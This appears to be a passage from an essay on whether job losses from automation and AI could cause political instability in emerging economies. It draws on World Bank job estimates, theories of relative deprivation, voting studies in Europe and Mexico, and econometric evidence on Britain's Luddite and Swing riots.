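Rodrik suspects that countries which lose industry early also lose a source of political stability, though he calls this argument speculative. He reasons that factories bring together many workers with similar interests, who form unions and class-based parties. These organisations can make demands and strike bargains because they can promise that their members will go back to work if the government or the owners concede. Western European workers won social insurance and labour laws in this way, and owners got industrial peace. Where most townspeople work in tiny informal businesses, he argues, nobody can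 bargain for them, so politicians win support through personal appeal, favours and ethnic loyalty. Popular anger then has no regular outlet and breaks out in riots.

By Rodrik's dating, the factory share of employment peaked in 1989 in South Korea, which industrialised late, and in 1978 in Ghana, which never built a large factory workforce.

The first premise is half right for South Korea. Its factory workers built strong unions and held more than 3,000 strikes in the summer of 1987, but they did not build a sizeable class-based party. In that December's presidential election, the opposition vote split between two leaders, each strongest in his home region, and no labour party won seats in parliament until 2004. Brazil fits the premise better. Metalworkers who went on strike around São Paulo in the late 1970s helped found the Workers' Party, which won the presidency in 2002. Ghana has unions,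 mostly of public employees and miners, but no significant labour party, as Rodrik would expect.

On the second premise, South Korean workers did not bargain for democracy as the argument supposes. Students and middle-class marchers forced the military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections in June 1987, and the large wave of strikes came afterwards. A clearer bargain followed in February 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, when union leaders accepted easier layoffs in return for wider unemployment protection and new union rights. Members of one of the two union federations then voted the deal down, so even factory unions can't always hold their members to a deal. Some of Ghana's informal workers do bargain collectively. The union of private minibus drivers, for example, negotiates fares with the government.

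Ghana's experience fits the third premise but not the conclusion Rodrik draws from it. The country's two main parties have ethnic and regional strongholds, one in Ashanti and the other in Volta. Yet after the return to elections in 1992, voters removed the ruling party in 2000, 2008, 2016 and 2024. In 2008 one candidate lost by less than half a percentage point and accepted the result. South Korea's politics were also regional and personal, even when its factories employed the largest share of workers.

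Two countries aren't enough to refute a claim about what usually happens, and Ghana may be unusually lucky. But they suggest that factories are neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of politics Rodrik has in mind. It is more plausible to argue, more narrowly, that a government facing angry, unorganised people has nobody to negotiate with. That would affect how a protest ends more than whether it starts.

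### What the 1.2 billion and the 400 million count

The World Bank's warning that 1.2 billion young people will compete for 400 million jobs is the best-known estimate of jobs that will never be created. Allwork.Space's *Global Job Creation Falling Short By 800 Million, World Bank Warns* (2026) takes its headline from the difference between those figures. That difference is not a forecast of unemployment.

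The 1.2 billion figure counts everyone in developing countries who will be aged 15 to 24 in 2035. The World Bank's full study, *The Global Jobs Challenge*, treats it as an upper bound on the number of jobs needed and gives two smaller estimates. One subtracts people who leave the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). The other also accounts for the many adults who do not work, using each country's employment rate from 2010 to 2019.

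| What the estimate counts, 2025–35 | All developing countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Young people reaching working age | 1.2 billion | 332 million |
| Growth of the whole working-age population | 447 million | 234 million |
| The same growth, adjusted for the share who usually work | 269 million | 168 million |

The method used to estimate how many jobs are needed matters most for ageing countries. China will have about 169 million people aged 15 to 24 in 2035, the second-largest number after India, but its working-age population is shrinking, so many of them can fill jobs left by people who retire. Sub-Saharan Africa has few people near retirement, and it needs many jobs whichever method is used.

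The 400 million figure comes from an extrapolation that the World Bank calls illustrative. In that extrapolation, just over 400 million of the 1.2 billion will have a job in 2035, and about 300 million will be neither working nor in education or training. The Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* points out that the remaining 500 million or so will still be studying. Many of them will be 15 or 16. Students therefore account for most of the 800 million gap.

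The World Bank has itself blurred the distinction between new jobs and young people in work. Its web page *The Surest Path out of Poverty* refers to "only about 420 million jobs expected to be generated", which suggests new jobs. But a young man who takes over a retiring bus driver's job counts among the young people in work, although he fills an existing job.

Not all of the 300 million will be unemployed, since some will be caring for children, ill, or not looking for work. The International Labour Organization's news release *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth* puts the number of unemployed people of all ages worldwide at 186 million in 2026. Developing countries already had about 240 million young people outside work, education and training in 2025. On these figures, that group grows by about 60 million in a decade, which is serious but much smaller than 800 million.

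Automation is only one possible cause of the shortage. The World Bank also blames weak investment, trade barriers, public debt and slow growth, and it considers AI's net effect on jobs uncertain. It expects developing economies' potential growth (the pace they can sustain) to average 4 per cent a year in the 2020s, down from 6 per cent in the 2000s. In these countries, each percentage point of growth is associated with about 0.2 points of employment growth, so by a rough calculation the slowdown would reduce employment growth by 0.4 points a year. If about 2.8 billion people have jobs, that is 11 million fewer new jobs a year, or 110 million over a decade.

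For comparison, the World Bank considers 4.5 per cent of jobs in poorer countries, about 125 million, to be at risk from generative AI. AI would probably have to eliminate all of them to reduce employment as much as slow growth. This comparison leaves out robots and the jobs that AI might prevent from being created. It also treats the link between growth and jobs as fixed, although that link varies greatly between countries. The Center for Global Development notes that South Korea absorbed workers as it industrialised, while India grew rapidly as the share of its people in work declined.

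### Where the people who are not hired go

Few people in a poor country can afford to be unemployed for long, so most find informal work instead. *The Global Jobs Challenge* explains that a downturn in these countries tends to push workers from formal into informal jobs and reduce their hours and earnings, so total employment hardly changes. World unemployment can therefore stay near 4.9 per cent, the rate Lennon (2026) reports in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, while good jobs remain scarce.

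Informal work absorbs people partly by dividing the same income among more of them. Suppose ten vendors outside a bus station sell 500 meals a day, or 50 each. Five school-leavers whom a factory did not hire set up stalls beside them, and the lower prices and shorter queues raise sales to 600 meals. All fifteen have work, but each sells only 40 meals, so the original ten lose at least a fifth of their revenue. They bear part of the loss from the jobs the factory did not create, probably without knowing it. Rodrik reports a similar pattern on a large scale. Informal work grew in Latin America as manufacturing shrank, and Africans who move to cities are crowding into petty services.

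Exported services could in principle replace factories, but Rodrik points out that industries such as software and finance need skilled workers, whereas factories could employ people with little schooling. Most other services depend on local customers, so they can't grow much faster than local incomes.

Other young people stay in education, though it is hard to tell those who want a degree from those who are waiting for a job to open up. Longer schooling is mostly good, but it delays the search for work and can raise students' expectations. The jobs they expect may be getting scarcer. Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026*, a summary of an International Labour Organization report, describes a decline in middle-skilled work such as clerical support and sales, which overlaps with the occupations most exposed to AI. Educated people without suitable work have taken a leading part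 in many protests.

According to the World Bank's *What four charts reveal about the global jobs challenge*, the share of young people outside work, education and training rose between 2013 and 2023 in almost three-quarters of the countries with the youngest populations, but in only a third of other countries. Automation probably explains little of this, since many of the youngest countries have few robots and poor internet access.

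### Migration and the money migrants send home

People who can't find work at home may look for it abroad. The World Bank estimates that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than those countries received in foreign direct investment and aid combined. In Nepal, these remittances equal roughly a quarter of national income. They pay for food, school fees and houses, which creates work for shopkeepers and builders.

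A country can lose income when firms abroad automate, even in an industry it does not have itself. If a Gulf construction firm starts to use factory-made walls and robotic bricklayers, it may recruit fewer workers from Nepal or Bangladesh. Families there then receive less in remittances, local shops lose customers, and young people who would have left stay and compete for work at home. The government also receives less foreign currency to pay for imports.

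Employers have replaced migrants with machines before. At the end of 1964 the United States ended a programme that had admitted nearly half a million Mexican farm workers a year, hoping to raise Americans' wages. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had not, and found no gain in farm wages. Growers switched to machines where they could, such as mechanical tomato harvesters, and cut back on some crops where they couldn't. In that case restricting migration led to automation, but the argument about remittances depends on the reverse, that cheaper machines lead employers to recruit fewer migrants, and the evidence for that is thinner.

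Ageing in rich countries makes their demand for migrant workers harder to predict. If a Japanese factory buys a robot because it cannot find workers, nobody in Japan loses a job, but the robot may fill a vacancy that a Vietnamese or Indonesian worker could have taken. Ageing also increases the demand for nurses and carers, whose work is harder to automate, so countries that send nurses abroad, such as the Philippines, may do better than those that send mainly builders and factory workers.

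## How lost work becomes political grievance

People who lose work, or never find any, don't necessarily hold the government responsible. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about when they do.

### Poverty and relative deprivation

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the American political scientist Ted Gurr traced political violence to relative deprivation, the gap people perceive between the conditions of life they believe they are entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. Unlike poverty, which an outsider can measure, relative deprivation depends on what people expect, so a poor person may feel none and a fairly comfortable one may feel a lot.

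Suppose a farm labourer earns $80 a month and has never expected more. His neighbour earned $300 in a television factory, lost the job to a machine and now makes $150 driving a motorcycle taxi. The driver earns almost twice as much as the labourer, but in Gurr's theory he is more likely to rebel because he earns only half of what he thinks he deserves.

Gurr described several ways in which a gap can open between what people expect and what they get, and automation could cause all of them. The taxi driver's expectations stayed the same while his income fell. If software has made office jobs scarce, a diploma can raise a school-leaver's hopes of getting one without improving her prospects. In a country whose factories hire for twenty years and then stop, hopes and incomes may rise together until the hiring ends, after which only hopes keep rising.

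In *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962), James Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when a short, sharp reversal follows a long period of improvement. On a graph, people's actual satisfaction rises and then falls, like an upside-down J, while their expectations keep rising. His cases were the Russian revolution of 1917, the Egyptian revolution of 1952 and Dorr's Rebellion, an armed attempt in 1842 to widen the right to vote in Rhode Island, where the growth of textile mills had given way to a slump.

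Davies chose countries that had revolts, so his cases don't show how often a reversal happens without one. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 interrupted about three decades of growth in Indonesia, South Korea and Malaysia, but it forced out the ruler only in Indonesia. The J-curve also fits layoffs, which can produce a sharp drop in one town, better than it fits jobs that are never created, which tend to flatten the curve.

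### Why growth can unsettle a country

Automation usually raises output, and the economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast growth can cause unrest. He said that it pulls people away from the villages, castes and extended families that gave them a place in society, and that it creates newly rich people who want political power to match their money and newly poor people who resent their fall.

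Average income can rise while most people lose income. Suppose ten people each earn $100, and a new machine raises the income of two of them to $250 while the other eight drop to $95. Total income rises 26 per cent, from $1,000 to $1,260, but eight of the ten are poorer and can see who gained. Robots had a milder version of this effect in Viet Nam, where the least educated workers lost formal jobs while total employment grew.

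Samuel Huntington, another American political scientist, turned the argument into three ratios in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968):

- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Nobody can put numbers into these formulas, but they show the order of the reasoning. Social mobilisation (schooling, city life and the mass media) leads people to want more. If the economy does not supply it, they become frustrated. If they cannot improve their position by moving or changing jobs, they turn to politics. The country becomes unstable if its parties, courts and other institutions are too weak to handle their demands.

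Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* links economic change to instability through three ratios. Automation would matter most in the second, which relates political participation to social frustration divided by mobility opportunities. Factory jobs have been one of the main ways up for people with little schooling, so losing those jobs reduces their mobility opportunities. The third ratio relates instability to political participation divided by the strength of political institutions. It suggests that the same frustration could produce a new political party in one country and riots in another.

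Writers on the Arab uprisings of 2011 often use this kind of reasoning. An article republished by Arab America describes "unhappy development", in which people grew less satisfied with their lives while incomes rose. Governments had offered public-sector jobs and subsidised services in return for political quiet, but could no longer afford them. A column from the Economic Research Forum likewise attributes the uprisings more to the gap between expectations and reality than to hardship itself. These accounts have the same weakness as Davies's, because they start from an uprising and work backwards to its causes.

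Studies that cover many places, including those without protests, have found less evidence that economic hardship leads to protest. Binder's conference abstract *Explaining the Geography of Discontent* describes earlier research as inconclusive, with rather weak links between economic indicators and protest. He argues that shocks set off protests mainly in regions that already had economic and social problems, and where the mix of local industries spreads the harm across different groups.

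### Marienthal, where unemployment produced resignation

The best-known evidence against a simple link between job loss and revolt comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people. Almost all of its families depended on one textile mill, which closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village soon afterwards and published *Marienthal* in 1933.

Political life there shrank, and people read and met less even though they had far more time for both. Gurr's theory would, at first sight, predict trouble instead, because the workers had fallen far below what they were used to and belonged to one of the best-organised labour movements in Europe. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious daily newspaper dropped by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, while those to a lighter party paper with more entertainment dropped by 27 per cent. Loans from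 the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them.

The researchers described most families as resigned. These families kept the house in order and looked after their children, but they made no plans and had cut their wants to bare necessities. This is one way to reconcile Marienthal with Gurr, since the gap between expectations and reality also closes if people stop expecting anything. Some anger remained, but people often directed it at each other. Anonymous reports that neighbours were working while on relief became more common, and most proved false.

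Marienthal is a single village, and two of its features limit the comparison with today's emerging economies. Many families there received unemployment relief, at least for a time, whereas a dismissed worker in Lagos or Dhaka usually has to find informal work within days. That may leave her less time for politics than the villagers had, but it keeps her in contact with other people. Marienthal had also lost its only large employer, so its workers had nobody left to strike against.

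The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, reports in a summary of research on automation and voting that radical-right parties win over people who fear a fall in status, such as routine workers who are just getting by, while people already in hardship tend to be politically apathetic. If the same holds in emerging economies, governments there have more to fear from people who still have jobs but expect to lose them than from those already in hardship.

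Resignation among the unemployed did not keep Austria stable either. The chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, shut down parliament in March 1933. When the socialists called a general strike in February 1934, it largely failed, partly because people who still had jobs were afraid of losing them. Mass unemployment may have weakened workers' resistance and made it easier for the government to end democracy.

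### Whom people blame

Anger over lost jobs becomes political only if people blame someone whom political action can affect. Suppose two towns in the same emerging economy, Kela and Moro, each have a factory that employs 1,500 people to make electric motors, and each loses 1,000 jobs that paid $3,000 a year.

In Kela, the owner installs machines that cost $1 million a year and save $3 million in wages. Everyone sees the machines arrive and knows who bought them. The owner gains $2 million a year, and the 500 remaining workers can strike for a share of it, demanding severance pay, retraining or slower dismissals. The government might enter the dispute only as a mediator, unless it sends in the police.

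Moro's factory sells its motors to a German company. The company installs robots in Germany, makes most of the motors itself and cancels two-thirds of its order. People in Moro never see the robots. Their employer is also losing money, so a strike would gain them little, and the German company is out of reach. That leaves the government. The usual demand, a tariff on foreign goods, would not help because Moro needs foreigners to buy its motors. The town can instead ask for subsidies, public works or cash, but taxpayers elsewhere would have to fund them.

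Automation abroad is therefore harder to protest against, but protests against it are more likely to reach the government. If the German company had reduced its orders over ten years, many people in Moro might never have connected their troubles with robots.

Moro's situation is common in Mexico. The political scientists Boix, González-Rostani and Owen give examples in *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (2025). Ford moved 3,250 jobs from Mexico to Michigan and Ohio in 2016. Carrier, which makes air conditioners, planned to move a plant from Indianapolis to Mexico, then accepted American subsidies to stay and spent them on automation. The Mexicans Carrier would have hired missed out on those jobs, and few of them could have known it.

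Even when machines are plainly the cause, people often blame foreigners. *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports that, in national surveys over a decade, Americans like new technology despite their worries about jobs. Wu concludes from a survey experiment that people respond to the threat of automation by supporting restrictions on outsiders, in the hope of protecting domestic workers. In a psychology experiment by other researchers, participants choosing whom to dismiss picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was restructuring.

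Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that economic nationalists are more comfortable restricting trade than automation because they want their country to be self-sufficient and hesitate to restrict its strongest industries, which in a rich country include high technology. This reasoning should apply less to a country that imports its robots, where a politician could attack both the machines and the foreigners who sell them. Yet Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024, praised technical progress. After opening a highly automated distribution centre in 2020, he said that public spending and private investment also had to create work for ordinary people.

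People's interpretation of AI may matter as much as its effects. The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A government could face anger over AI before AI has taken many jobs, or over layoffs that AI did not cause.

### How exposed people vote

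Researchers can study votes more precisely than anger, and the clearest evidence comes from rich countries. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

A person's current job is a poor guide to how much automation has affected them, because someone who lost a car factory job may now be a delivery driver. The researchers therefore used people's characteristics and the labour market before robots spread to estimate which jobs each person would probably have had then. They combined these probabilities with scores for how easily machines can do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in that country and year. A young man with little schooling in a car-making region would count as highly exposed to automation even if he had never worked in a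 factory.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the researchers work. The difference is large because average support for these parties in the sample was about 5 per cent, but most exposed people still did not vote for them. The result held when the researchers accounted for hostility to immigration, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation.

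Left-wing parties did not benefit, which is odd because workers whose jobs machines could do tend to want more redistribution. In an earlier working paper, *We Were the Robots* (2019), the same three researchers suggested that voters no longer believed promises of redistribution from governments with tight budgets, and that the main parties of left and right had come to offer similar economic policies. Trade unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, had also weakened. In a later study of 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, Anelli, Colantone, Stanig and a fourth researcher found that regions more exposed to robots lost union members because jobs moved from unionised industries to others.

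The closest equivalent for emerging economies is a study of Mexico by Boix and colleagues. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. They predicted each zone's exposure to American robots from its export factories in 1990, the growth of robots in the same industries in the United States and how much those industries relied on Mexican parts. For their instrument, they used data on robots in nine European countries instead of the United States. Exposure was highest in northern cities such as Ciudad Juárez and Tijuana.

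In Mexico's 2024 presidential election, more exposed zones gave more votes to Claudia Sheinbaum, the candidate of Morena, which Boix and colleagues classify as left-populist, while parties to its right lost support. The researchers think discontent moved voters left because campaigning against immigration makes little sense in a country that sends migrants abroad, and because Latin America has a long tradition of left-wing populism. The pattern does not hold in all poorer countries. Boix and colleagues cite a study of Brazil by Paula Rettl, in which falling exports reduced support for the left-wing Workers' Party as people turned to evangelical churches for help.

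The effect in Mexico is small. The researchers' estimates imply that a zone with one standard deviation more exposure gave Sheinbaum a little under one percentage point more of the vote, in an election she won by more than 30 points. Zones with more robots of their own also leaned towards her, though that estimate is less certain. Those robots seem to have added jobs, so lost work may not be the whole explanation.

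These results are evidence that votes changed, not that politics became less stable. Morena was already in power in 2024, so the extra votes from exposed areas helped the government. López Obrador's government had raised the minimum wage, expanded cash programmes and restricted the subcontracting of workers. In Coahuila, a northern state that makes steel and cars, thousands of people lost their jobs in 2019–20. Morena promised to intervene and gained votes there in 2021 and 2024, so people expressed their grievance through ordinary elections.

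Elections might even slow automation. In *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy*, Roy and Saha model a developing country in which automation pushes low-skilled workers out of modern industry and into the backward sector, where their arrival lowers wages. People already working there therefore have reason to fear automation, even if they have never worked with the machines. The model predicts that parties seeking office will promise to block automation completely if the backward sector is large enough.

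Voting can still threaten a country's political system if the winners change the rules. After winning Mexico's 2024 election, Morena amended the constitution so that voters elect judges. Its critics see this as an attack on the separation of powers, while its supporters see it as more democracy. Automation can have played only a small part in that victory. The European results are more worrying in one respect, because people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy itself as well as with the government of the day.

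### Educated people without suitable work

Automation might disappoint the expectations of graduates as well as factory workers. Huntington thought that unemployment was more destabilising among people with more education, and that many modernising countries were producing graduates faster than jobs. In 2012, the economists Campante and Chor tested a version of this idea in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* Eight of the 20 countries with the largest gains in average schooling between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, and several of them, including Tunisia and Egypt, also had high unemployment.

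Their explanation relies on more than grievance. Education gives people skills that are useful both at work and in politics, such as writing, speaking and organising. An engineer with a good job gives up a day's good pay to attend a demonstration, while an engineer who sells phone cards gives up very little. Poor job prospects therefore reduce what people give up by protesting, especially if they are educated. They matter less for voting, which takes little time.

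Surveys from 40 countries in 2005–07 fit this account. People with at least some secondary schooling were more willing to demonstrate in countries where schooling had expanded quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. Voting showed no such clear pattern. A companion paper, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, used data on individuals and found that education was more strongly associated with protest among people who earned less than their schooling would predict.

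Campante and Chor also found that between 1990 and 2009, countries were more likely to change leaders where unemployment was high, and more likely still where schooling had also risen quickly. Among countries with large gains in schooling and high unemployment, 13 of the 19 outside the Middle East changed their chief executive between 2005 and 2009, compared with two of the eight in the Middle East. Nearly all of the 19 were democracies. Campante and Chor suggest that voters there could remove leaders peacefully, while discontent in the Middle East built up until people protested in the streets.

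Campante and Chor caution that they have not proved that schooling and unemployment cause governments to change. Two of their remarks about the future can be roughly checked against later events. They said they would not be shocked by instability in Kazakhstan, and in January 2022 protests that began over fuel prices spread across the country and led the cabinet to resign, though the president stayed. They also thought China might become less stable if it created too few jobs for its graduates. Official youth unemployment in Chinese cities passed 21 per cent in 2023, without a comparable uprising.

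AI could add to the number of educated people without suitable work. Earlier machines mostly took over routine tasks, but AI can also do analytical and creative ones, so a degree offers less protection than it did. Some observers expect skilled workers to resist more effectively than factory workers, since they write well, know how officials work and often live in the capital. Campante and Chor's reasoning supports this, because a programmer who can find only badly paid work has the skills and time to organise.

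On the other hand, these workers are few in most emerging economies, and many don't share a workplace. A call centre with a thousand people on one floor resembles Marx's factory, but freelancers who compete for jobs on a website may never meet. It is also unclear what to blame for the lost jobs. When Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, its chief executive said the cause was a skills mismatch, not AI. Technology workers' unions protested, but their demands were mostly about the company and labour law, and the protests stayed small.

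Losing a skilled job may also harm people in ways that money does not make up for. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of those with jobs valued them mainly for the pay, and the rest valued purpose, companionship or status more. One worker in five said they would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income 20 per cent above their salary.

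Survey respondents who worked mainly for the money were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects overall. But when people expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply among those who valued work for other reasons. Jacobs examined political alienation in most depth in Britain, and India was the only emerging economy in the survey. People who already distrust politics may be quicker to expect the worst from AI.

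## Machine breaking in Britain, 1811–1832

People who share a grievance over lost work often do not act on it together. The best-documented case where they did is early industrial Britain, where textile workers smashed knitting frames and looms from 1811 and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830. Britain then had a young population, wages had barely risen for decades, and at most 3 per cent of English people could vote for parliament. In these respects it resembled some of today's emerging economies more than modern Britain. Court records, newspapers and threatening letters survive for thousands of incidents, so economists can compare places with and without riots.

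Machine breaking was an old tactic by 1811, and it did not always have much to do with automation. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Griffin describes London weavers who burned new looms in 1675 because one man with such a loom could do the work of nearly twenty. Griffin also describes striking miners near Newcastle who wrecked winding gear and pumping engines in 1789. Those machines had replaced nobody, but wrecking them stopped production and put pressure on the owners, a tactic that the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". Machine breaking is therefore weak evidence that workers objected to the machines themselves.

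### The Luddites

The Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers, and they attacked different machines in different regions.

| Region | Workers | Main targets | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | Framework knitters, who made stockings | Wide knitting frames | Lower pay per piece, untrained workers, shoddy goods |
| Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears | Shearing frames | Machines that did the croppers' own job |
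| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers and spinners | Steam-powered looms | Lower pay, together with high food prices |

Machine breaking began among the knitters. Most rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work. Their employers, called hosiers, cut the rate per piece when sales fell. Some hosiers also used wide frames to knit flat cloth, which they cut and sewed into cheap stockings. Women and apprentices could do this work with little training.

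In February 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, removed the jack-wires from knitting frames and left them in churches, to be held until the knitters were treated better. When that failed, a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames there on 11 March. Later that year a group attacked a hosier's house in nearby Bulwell. The defenders shot one man dead, but the rest got in and destroyed every wide frame, leaving the ordinary ones alone. The attackers took the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who was said to have flattened the workings of his frame with a hammer.

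The government responded with soldiers, spies and harsher laws. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking frames from fourteen years' transportation (forced exile to a penal colony) to death. In Yorkshire, armed groups attacked whole mills. Soldiers drove off one group at Rawfolds mill in April 1812, and two attackers died. Other Luddites then murdered a mill owner, and his killers were hanged in January 1813.

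Historians disagree about how much the machines themselves mattered. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, argues that the first Luddites least fit the popular image of workers opposed to new machines, because they were defending rates of pay and the customs of their trade. Wide frames had long made other goods without dispute. A Nottingham newspaper reported in December 1811 that workers were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the poor-quality goods made on them.

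Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, goes further and calls machines merely the most accessible targets. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had closed export markets, and bad harvests had made food expensive. Binfield's main evidence is that the attacks stopped after the government lifted its trade restrictions, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions, even though factories kept using machines. The timing is suggestive, but soldiers and spies were also at work in those months, so it cannot show which of these changes ended the attacks.

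Mokyr and his colleagues argue that historians have exaggerated workers' fear of machines. This view therefore fits the East Midlands fairly well, but it fits Yorkshire badly because the shearing frame did exactly the work that croppers did. The slump, high food prices and the machines all affected the same towns at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the unrest. The farm riots of 1830 are easier to study because threshing machines had reached some villages and not others.

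### Captain Swing

Threshing means beating harvested grain to separate it from the husks. English labourers did it by hand in barns, with a jointed stick called a flail, and the work provided up to half of their winter income. One Canterbury landowner reckoned that the 23 barns in a parish without machines gave at least fifteen men work until May.

Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but the machines improved and fell in price after 1810. According to Caprettini and Voth, a horse-driven machine raised output per worker fivefold and a water-driven one tenfold. Threshing that had occupied ten men from November to March would then need only one or two workers, and farmers often hired women and boys because they were cheaper. In 1834, parishes with recorded machines had winter unemployment about two percentage points higher than other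 parishes, but similar summer unemployment.

Labourers were already struggling for other reasons. Landowners had fenced off, or enclosed, much of the common land where poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. Hundreds of thousands of men had come home from the wars against Napoleon, and the harvest of 1829 failed. In 1816 and 1822 labourers in eastern England had broken threshing machines, and the courts had hanged several rioters.

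The new wave began in Kent in August 1830. On the 24th, a couple of dozen men broke a machine in the Elham valley after warning local farmers to stop using theirs. The gang grew and broke more machines for four weeks before the magistrates met to discuss it. At trial, the court could have sent the men to Australia for seven years, but it gave them four days in gaol, partly because the local authorities feared reprisals. Griffin argues that labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as a vindication and that it helped turn a local dispute into a national one.

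By late November the riots had reached Sussex, Hampshire, Berkshire, Wiltshire and East Anglia. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", a name that may come from the swinging part of the flail. Rioters demanded an end to the machines, higher wages and more generous poor relief. Some small farmers backed them in return for help in getting the clergy to reduce tithes, the share of farm income that went to the church. In parts of Hampshire with few threshing machines, crowds pulled down workhouses instead.

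There were more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, so most incidents had some other target.

A new government took office in November and sent in the army, and by December the authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but most of the condemned were not executed. Griffin reports that the authorities hanged 19 people, transported 505 and imprisoned 644.

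### Did the machines cause the riots?

Caprettini and Voth located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, such as a notice of a farm for lease with its equipment. They added machines listed in official surveys of farming, then matched the locations with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes, the smallest units of local government.

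The chance of at least one riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one. After controlling for population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women and the distance from Elham and from the nearest newspaper, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. This is a large difference, since the average parish had 0.31 riots, but it is only a correlation, and farmers' fear of riots may hide part of the machines' effect.

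Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrument, which in the version published in 2020 is heavy clay soil rather than the wheat yields and streams of their earlier work. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soil because clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with heavy soil thus had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how angry the labourers were.

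The calculation is short. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with nothing else had on average 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the missing machines explain all of the missing riots, which gives

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine.

When the researchers also allowed for differences between regions, the figure was about 6.6. Both are more than sixteen times the simple estimate.

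Poor records explain part of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. Many parishes counted as machine-free therefore had machines, which makes the two groups look more alike and shrinks the simple estimate.

The same gaps probably inflate the larger estimate. If the records include only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, then 0.034 fewer recorded machines means about 0.3 fewer real ones. The estimated effect per real machine would be about 0.7 riots instead of 6.4.

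Even after this adjustment, the larger estimate is too high. The records contain about 600 machines, which at 6.4 riots each would account for some 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. The simple estimate attributes about 220 riots to machines, or 7 per cent. Soil may have influenced riots in some other way. Wheat districts on light soil may have had larger farms with more hired men, and the census of 1801 did not separate farmers from the labourers they employed. Riots also spread between neighbouring parishes, which tend to have similar soil, so the method may attribute to a machine riots that people copied from a neighbouring parish.

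Caprettini and Voth tested their instrument, soil type, by comparing parishes with heavy and light soil before 1830. The two groups had about the same amount of unrest and were similar in population density, occupations and spending on poor relief. A difference in unrest appeared only after threshing machines had spread. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the machines caused some of the riots, but the share could be anywhere from a small fraction to most of them.

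Swing was also an unusual case of automation. Threshing occupied much of the rural workforce for months each year, and the machine created no new skilled jobs for the men it replaced. Telephone operators and secretaries, by contrast, were a small part of the workforce and lost their jobs gradually. Caprettini and Voth accept that technology has rarely caused unrest so far, and they link the Swing riots to rapid job losses concentrated in particular regions.

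### Leaving or protesting

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when their situation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and protest, which he called voice. In 1830 a labourer who had lost his winter threshing work could exit by looking for work in a growing industrial town, if one was within reach.

Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The median distance was 74 kilometres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land, presumably because families there had little to live on besides wages. Generous poor relief seems to have weakened it.

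The researchers call these results suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on half of the parishes at a time and they had to rely on simple correlations. Distance from a factory town may also reflect other regional differences. Many of the manufacturing centres were in the north and the Midlands, far from Kent, and although the researchers allowed for distance from Elham, northern farming differed from southern farming in other ways.

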